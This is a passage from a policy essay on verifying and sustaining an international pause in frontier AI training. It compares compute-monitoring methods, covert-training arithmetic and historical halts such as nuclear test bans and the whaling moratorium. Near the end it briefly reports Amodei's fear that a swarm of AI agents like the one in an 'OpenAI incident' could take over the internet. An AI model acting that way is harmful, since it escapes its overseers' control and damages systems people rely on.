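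None of this removes the fear of spying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a survey led from Oxford, proposes a way to check a computation without showing it to the other side. The developer's equipment would produce a "cryptographic commitment" for each piece of data and code it used. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if someone later altered it. The developer would then send the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Software there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, test whether the work had followed the rules, and release only the result. The sensor at the missile plant played a similar role under the 1987 treaty.

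The commitments could come from the chips. Leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can prove which program ran. The commitments could also come from separate devices that record traffic on the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think that companies could develop and install such devices much faster than new chip features, perhaps within months, though they admit that nobody knows how hard this would be on a large scale. They conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. In *AI Verification*, an article in Lawfare, Harack (2026) argued that such tools would spare states and companies from exposing their secrets.

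More recent work supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that confidential computing on AI chips still needs research before a regulator or treaty body could rely on it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone are a weak check on hidden computing, but help much more if inspectors can rerun the work the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips, but does not address undeclared chips.

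| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public records | Large data centres | Researchers already use them |
| Sales and ownership records | Who owns most AI chips | Partial records exist, but no treaty registry |
| Cameras | Tampering with chips or cables | Standard in data centres, but no international inspectors have access |
| Confidential computing | Which program a chip ran | Available on leading chips, but not ready for a treaty |
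| Power measurements | Roughly how much work the chips did | Tested in experiments |
| Network recorders | Data entering and leaving a group of chips | Proposed designs |
| Weight snapshots and training records | Whether a developer declared its training runs truthfully | Proposed design |
| Neutral data centre | Whether a computation followed the rules | Idea |

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which nuclear inspection methods could carry over to AI. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations. Only three would have anyone rerun declared work, although that check seems to add the most to the others.

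### A forbidden run, step by step

Suppose that a government secretly trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s. Each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run needs:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

This takes three days on 10,000 chips, roughly the number at the smallest site that satellites can find reliably, and 29 days on 1,000 chips. It takes about five years on 16 chips, the most that the draft agreement would let anyone keep undeclared, or two years if the operator uses faster, less precise arithmetic.

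Detection is weakest for a site with 1,000 chips, which is about a tenth of the size at which satellites become reliable. Monitors would have only a month to find it, and after that they would have to look for a file of model weights. A nuclear explosion, by contrast, leaves debris or a seismic record that analysts can study for years. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and a government that promised to delete such a file could not prove that it had kept no copy.

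The calculation also changes as the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. The draft agreement cites a threefold fall each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, counting all stages of training. The table shows how long 16 chips would take to train a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the pause began.

| Years into the pause | Compute needed, falling threefold a year | Time on 16 chips | Compute needed, falling tenfold a year | Time on 16 chips |
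|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,808 days | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,808 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 603 days | 10²³ | 181 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 201 days | 10²² | 18 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days | 10²¹ | 2 days |

The compute needed to train the model falls to 10²² FLOP after two years at the tenfold rate, or a little over four years at the threefold rate. The draft agreement allows that much training without approval, so there would be no breach to detect unless the parties had lowered the threshold.

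Nobody knows the true rate with any confidence. Epoch AI's 80 percent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. At those rates, the model would fall under the lower threshold after anything from 14 months to more than six years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about ten but calls its method unreliable, since individual results ran from 2 to 400. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest overall figure. Lower estimates tend to rely on older models. One of those compared in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) was that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year, but its data ended in 2023. Researchers have few models to work with because companies often keep their training compute secret.

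### Would training keep getting cheaper during a pause?

All of these rates come from years when companies were building larger and larger models, and a pause might slow the improvement even without a ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important advances save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, but for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might have been only twentyfold. If much of the measured progress came from making models bigger, progress should slow when governments cap model size.

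That is encouraging for supporters of a pause, but they shouldn't rely on it. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress came from better training data, some of which existing models generate. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers. In one early example, the smaller model kept 97 percent of the larger one's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Most proposals for a pause would leave today's models in use, so developers could still use them to train new models with less compute.

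### How long monitors could keep up

The optimists have a strong case on new chips, because production is so concentrated that governments could track it soon after reaching an agreement, and hidden stocks could then no longer grow. Their case on known data centres is also reasonable, provided that governments pay for the missing technology and allow its installation. If the technical checks failed, inspectors could insist that operators switch the chips off, which is crude and expensive but easy to confirm. Harack and colleagues also assumed unfavourable conditions, in which algorithms improve quickly and developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

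Finding hidden chips is the hardest part of detecting a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to become unworkable first as the compute needed for a breach falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more places to search. They think a secret site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000. A million missing chips might be harmless if they were spread among thousands of owners, but 10,000 of them in one place could complete the forbidden training run in three days, and those 10,000 would become more useful every year.

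Training across several sites would make the search even harder, because a developer could combine clusters that are each small enough to be legal. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of undeclared clusters or lowering the permitted size. But a lower limit would subject more universities and ordinary businesses to inspection because of what a few others might do.

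Secret military data centres are a political obstacle as well as a technical one. A government with no forbidden programme still has to convince its rival of that, but it may refuse to open a classified site for reasons unrelated to AI. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that a future inspector would see less of it. This is easy now but will be much harder once the buildings are finished.

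Capabilities could rise during a pause without any breach for monitors to detect. Developers can often get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer, and most proposals would allow this. If a model became dangerous in this way, governments would have to control its use. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Monitors who cannot reliably find 1,000 chips would be very unlikely to find so few.

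Research leaves even less evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is an early attempt to work out how governments could verify a ban on such research, and Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would work only if the researchers stayed in cooperating countries, and it would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. AI researchers who looked for cheaper training methods during a pause would be as hard to observe as the Soviet weapons designers who prepared new tests during the 1958 moratorium. Any success would also make later breaches harder to find.

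## Why the halts lasted or failed, and whether an AI pause would last

Monitoring alone does not keep a halt in place. North Korea's nuclear tests and Norway's whaling were publicly known, but neither government stopped because of that. The Antarctic mining ban has lasted with only occasional inspections. The table compares what states gave up under each halt and how they could leave it.

| Halt | Value given up | Substitute | How the halt ends | How a state leaves | Penalties | Holdouts |
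|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing moratorium, 1958 (under 3 years) | All nuclear tests | Tiny laboratory experiments | When one side resumes | By saying so | None | France |
| Partial test ban, 1963 (63 years) | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | No end date | Three months' notice | None in the treaty | France, China |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 (30 years, not in force) | All nuclear explosions | Simulations, old test data | No end date | Six months' notice, once in force | Sanctions outside the treaty | India, Pakistan, North Korea |
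| Whaling moratorium, 1986 (40 years) | About 14,000 whales a year | Research whaling, vegetable oils | Three-quarters vote | Objection, or leaving the Commission | American fishing and trade penalties | Norway, Iceland, Japan |
| Antarctic mining ban, 1998 (28 years) | Possible future income | Minerals elsewhere | Amendment that 26 states can each veto | Only if an agreed amendment stalls | Arbitration, unused against Russia | None openly |
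| Cloning declaration, 2005 (21 years) | Cloned children, for whom demand was low | Fertility treatment | Not binding | Not needed | National criminal laws | 34 states voted no |

### What kept the halts in place

The simplest explanation is that the halts that lasted required little sacrifice. Governments had no Antarctic mines to close, and few people wanted a cloned child. The first two rows make a useful comparison because they involve the same three governments and the same weapons, five years apart. The 1958 halt covered every kind of test and collapsed, while the 1963 halt held and covered only the tests that governments could replace with underground ones. The move from promises to a treaty in 1963 may also have helped.

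Norway does not fit this explanation well. Few people want whale meat, yet the government still defends whaling. A halt can fail even when a country would lose little by stopping, if its government sees the halt as an attack on its rights. Japan gave up a hunt that filled its quotas because the United States threatened fishing rights that were worth more. The penalty for continuing therefore matters as much as the loss from stopping.

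A halt may also last because it continues by default when its members disagree. This has clearly helped the whaling moratorium, since the whaling countries wanted to resume but could not get the votes. The 1958 moratorium did not continue by default after its first year. The comprehensive test ban has the opposite default, since disagreement keeps it out of force, yet the major powers have observed it anyway. A default also binds only the states that stay, as Japan's departure from the Whaling Commission showed. Governments may accept a halt without an end date because they never expect to want to resume, in which case the open-ended wording does little to make the halt last.

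Visible harm seems to help start halts more than it helps maintain them. Fallout in milk helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty, and two oil spills turned governments against Antarctic mining. But public alarm about fallout was already high in 1961, and it did not prevent the Soviet Union from resuming tests that year. The treaty still holds, although few people worry about fallout today. Whaling is the exception, because campaigners have kept attention on it for half a century.

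The last explanation is that a few powerful states wanted the same thing. The United States and the Soviet Union accounted for most atmospheric testing, so their agreement achieved most of what a universal ban would have. The five declared nuclear powers all gained from a later ban that preserved their lead. Human cloning doesn't fit this explanation, because the United States and Britain disagreed over the treaty, yet neither has produced a known clone. The explanation is also nearly circular unless someone can identify the shared interest before the halt succeeds. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union apparently also shared an interest in stopping tests, but only until the Berlin crisis.

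The explanation that fits the most cases is how much a state would lose by stopping compared with how much it would lose by continuing. Negotiators can reduce the loss from stopping by leaving a substitute legal, or increase the loss from continuing by threatening something that a reluctant state values.

### What treaties achieve in general

Six halts can't show how often treaties work. Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined that broader question in a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

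*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable benefit overall. In these fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to achieve less. Effects were stronger when researchers measured them from signing than from ratification or entry into force.

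The result on oversight is a problem for plans to pause AI, which devote many pages to inspection. But a government cannot punish a breach that nobody has found, so monitoring may be necessary but not sufficient.

The study may not apply directly to a pause. Statistical evaluations work best when many countries join a treaty at different times, so they suit human rights agreements better than a test ban that depends on two superpowers. The team also compared results using Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A high value can come from a precise estimate of a small effect. States may also accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to obey, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. The 1963 treaty had no penalties, and the three governments that wrote it have apparently kept its central promise ever since.

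### When an agreement enforces itself

No world government can force a state to keep a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if each member prefers keeping it to leaving. The economist Scott Barrett's early models, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), suggested that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), he proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that this number depends on the problem, so three countries can be too many in one case while 200 are few enough in another.

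As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that each country that holds back makes every country safer by 3 points but gives up 5 points by doing so.

| Countries holding back | Result for each of them | Result for a country outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 |

Suppose each country that holds back loses 5 points but gives every country, including itself, 3 points. No country would hold back alone, because it would end up with 3 − 5 = −2. Two countries can keep an agreement that leaves each with 1 point, because if either leaves, the other will resume too and both will return to zero. A third country would get 6 points by staying out and only 4 by joining, so the members would have to offer it a reward or threaten a penalty worth more than 2 points. If each country that holds back loses 7 points instead of 5, two countries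 are no longer enough, since each would end up with 6 − 7 = −1.

This is moderately encouraging for AI, because two countries lead the field. But the example assumes that each country notices at once when the other leaves, which would not be true if one trained a model in secret.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains why an agreement has to attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially, all at once. Negotiators can easily achieve one of these by giving up another. Almost every country joined the United Nations climate convention and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. Similarly, the Antarctic ban has an excellent record partly because it has required so little of its members.

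The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' emissions, but its penalties were weak. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period. It could insist on a looser limit for that period or exceed the limit again. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 percent above its target.

Barrett contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members agreed not to trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. The threat was credible because such trade would have let production move abroad, so members had their own reasons to carry it out, though they never needed to. Rich members also paid the costs of poorer ones, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the replacements.

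The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement on superintelligence includes a similar threat: members would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Members would have good reason to follow through, because outsiders could use those chips to undo the halt. But under a pause, companies would have no replacement product as good as the one they gave up. The nearest equivalent is permission to keep selling models they have already trained.

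### What states and companies would give up

None of the earlier halts stopped an activity with as much commercial promise. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to go public, had been profitable for two straight quarters, and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure is a pitch to investors, but it gives an idea of what they expect. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations likewise thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

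Governments also see strategic value in AI. Trump wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long pause would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

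Advocates can reply that most proposals would leave existing models on sale, so companies would keep much of their present income. If all the companies stopped together, none would lose customers to a more advanced rival. Amodei makes a similar argument for coordinated pacing, though he rejects a pause. But investors have paid for data centres expecting better models, so halting development would hurt even companies whose sales held up.

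The advocates' more important reply is that both governments have reason to fear losing control of AI. In Katja Grace's game, a player who believes building is dangerous enough does best to hold back if the other player does. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the OpenAI incident could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

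Fear can sustain a halt only if both governments feel it at about the same time. Neither appeared to in mid-September 2026, when Trump rejected controls and China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering". By 19 November Xi was urging the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi went further toward cooperation than his ministry had, but he did not offer to stop training any AI models.

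### A lead of about three months

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If only American companies had paused for six months while others kept their pace, the others would have ended up about three months ahead. Even a six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up almost half of the lead if every American company adopted it.

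Sceptics also worry that a rival would exploit a joint pause. McCone feared in 1958 that a halt would let the Soviets catch up, and a rival today could do so by training in secret or improving its methods. In China, the suspicion is that a pause would protect the leader's advantage. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong, whom Forlini also quotes, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". A pause would preserve the gap if both sides kept it but close the gap if only the leader did, so each government can justify refusing by pointing to the outcome that would hurt it.

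One reply draws on Bethe's 1958 argument that further testing would erode the American lead. Similarly, a country with a three-month lead in AI has little to protect by racing, since one failed training run could erase that lead. The country behind has less reason to favor a pause and would probably want something in return.

The gap may also be wider than Raschka's figure, since he compared only public models and companies keep stronger ones to themselves. Some followers train their models on a stronger model's answers, so they might slow down if the leaders stopped releasing new models. Neither would keep a leader ahead if it paused alone for years. Eli Lifland's plan accounts for this by letting American companies resume.

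### Outsiders and the supply of chips

The 1963 treaty survived without France and China because their tests were few compared with those it prevented. But a pause meant to prevent superintelligence could fail if even one outsider built it, so the agreement would have to include or restrain every state capable of a frontier training run.

That list is short for now, and because so few companies make advanced chips, members could keep most newcomers from getting enough of them. Advocates see this as their best means of enforcement. It compares well with the American threat to Japan's fishing rights, which lost its force when American boats took over the fishing grounds. Chip factories take years to build and are much harder to replace than fishing grounds.

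Using chips to bring China into an agreement is harder. The United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the November summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Amodei wants to keep the export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. But a penalty works as leverage only if the other side can escape it by joining. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to agree and a strong reason to develop its own chips, which would gradually weaken the threat.

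Selling China more chips in return for joining would solve that problem, but China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. The institute's draft would reduce this risk by keeping the chips in monitored data centres, though a government that left the agreement could also expel the inspectors.

### A jump when the halt ends

Even a pause that everyone observed could end badly if developers resumed with better methods and far more chips. The Soviet Union did something similar in 1961, when it resumed testing with weapons it had worked on during the moratorium.

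Suppose a pause lasts three years, during which the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year and the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year. By the end, developers can perform 8 times as many operations, and each operation achieves as much as 27 did at the start, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 8 × 27, or 216. If research slows during the pause and the compute needed only halves each year, the factor is 8 × 8, or 64.

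Without the pause, developers could have reached the same 216-fold increase in three annual steps of sixfold each. The danger of a pause is that developers might then take all three steps at once, without studying the models in between. This matters because, as Amodei argued about the 2023 letter, researchers learn little about advanced AI from much weaker models.

Advocates have two replies. First, the parties could prevent the build-up by restricting research and capping chip production, as the institute's draft allows, though a research ban would be hard to enforce. Second, they could raise the training limit gradually. In the example, they could allow a sixfold increase, test the resulting models, and raise the limit again only if the tests went well. Gradual increases seem more practical, but the agreement would have to stay in force after the pause ends, when each side has the most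 to gain by skipping a step.

### Ending on conditions instead of a date

If a halt had a known end date, companies could stockpile chips and plan their largest training runs for the day after it ended. Many advocates therefore prefer a halt that ends when certain conditions are met, such as a long record of success in controlling AI systems.

The whaling moratorium shows how such a halt can go wrong. The condition for resuming whaling was, in effect, a safe method for setting catch limits. The Commission came to have such a method but would not use it, so whaling countries had reason to feel that no evidence would ever be enough.

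An AI agreement could face worse disputes than the whaling moratorium, because it is harder to measure whether an AI system can be trusted than to count whales. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could prolong the halt for its own advantage. If both wanted to resume, they could declare the conditions met too early. To reduce these risks, the parties could agree in advance on who judges the evidence and what result would automatically lift the halt. That would weaken the default of continuing the halt, which has protected whales for forty years, but it would give a reluctant government a reason to wait for the result instead of planning its exit.

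### What the public and specialists think

In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

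These answers don't amount to support for a pause, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may only want it to slow down. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Polls also can't measure how people would feel after a year without better models, or after reading that a rival had broken the agreement.

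AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to the contamination of a fishing crew in 1954. Amodei acknowledges that the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a serious incident. The Cuban missile crisis gives her view some support, since it helped restart the talks that led to the 1963 treaty.

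Specialists mostly expect something narrower than a pause. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini in September that any agreement between the United States and China was "a long way" off, because they had not settled which models to test or how. Chen thought they might discuss keeping AI out of the hands of people who would attack banks or infrastructure. Sam Altman was more hopeful, and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The 1963 treaty followed years of talks, but many other long negotiations have produced no agreement.

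### How much can six cases prove?

A basic weakness of the comparison with past halts is that people chose the cases because they were interesting. There are only six, and they are not independent, since three concern nuclear tests and involve mostly the same governments. People may also overlook failures because the successes are better known. In 1899, for example, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons. France, Germany and Russia did not join when others renewed the ban in 1907, and within a decade aircraft were bombing European cities. Few advocates of an AI pause mention this ban, although it covered a new technology with growing military value.

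Matthijs Maas's reply, that history also forgets technologies people quietly abandoned, is fair. But it suggests only that the true success rate is unknown.

A deeper objection is that no government in these cases halted a general-purpose technology that was already earning large revenues. Whaling was a shrinking industry with a single line of products. AI is useful to armies, hospitals and software companies, so more people would want exemptions from a pause. Advocates can answer that a pause would halt only the training of stronger models and leave existing ones in use, just as the test bans left nuclear weapons in place. This makes the difference smaller but does not remove it, because AI companies' plans depend on stronger models.

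The superpowers' decision to stop testing nuclear weapons refutes the claim that states never give up anything valuable. A sceptic can still make the narrower claim that rivals have never stopped developing something as profitable as AI while they were this closely matched, and none of the six cases refutes that. But the lack of a precedent doesn't make a pause impossible, since no rivals had agreed to a lasting nuclear test ban before 1963 either.

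A fairer test would take every halt that governments seriously proposed, including those they never agreed on, and look at how each turned out. The review by Hoffman and colleagues comes closest, because the team searched for studies systematically instead of choosing famous treaties. But it covers only treaties that exist, so even its discouraging results for security agreements leave out the proposals that failed before anyone signed.
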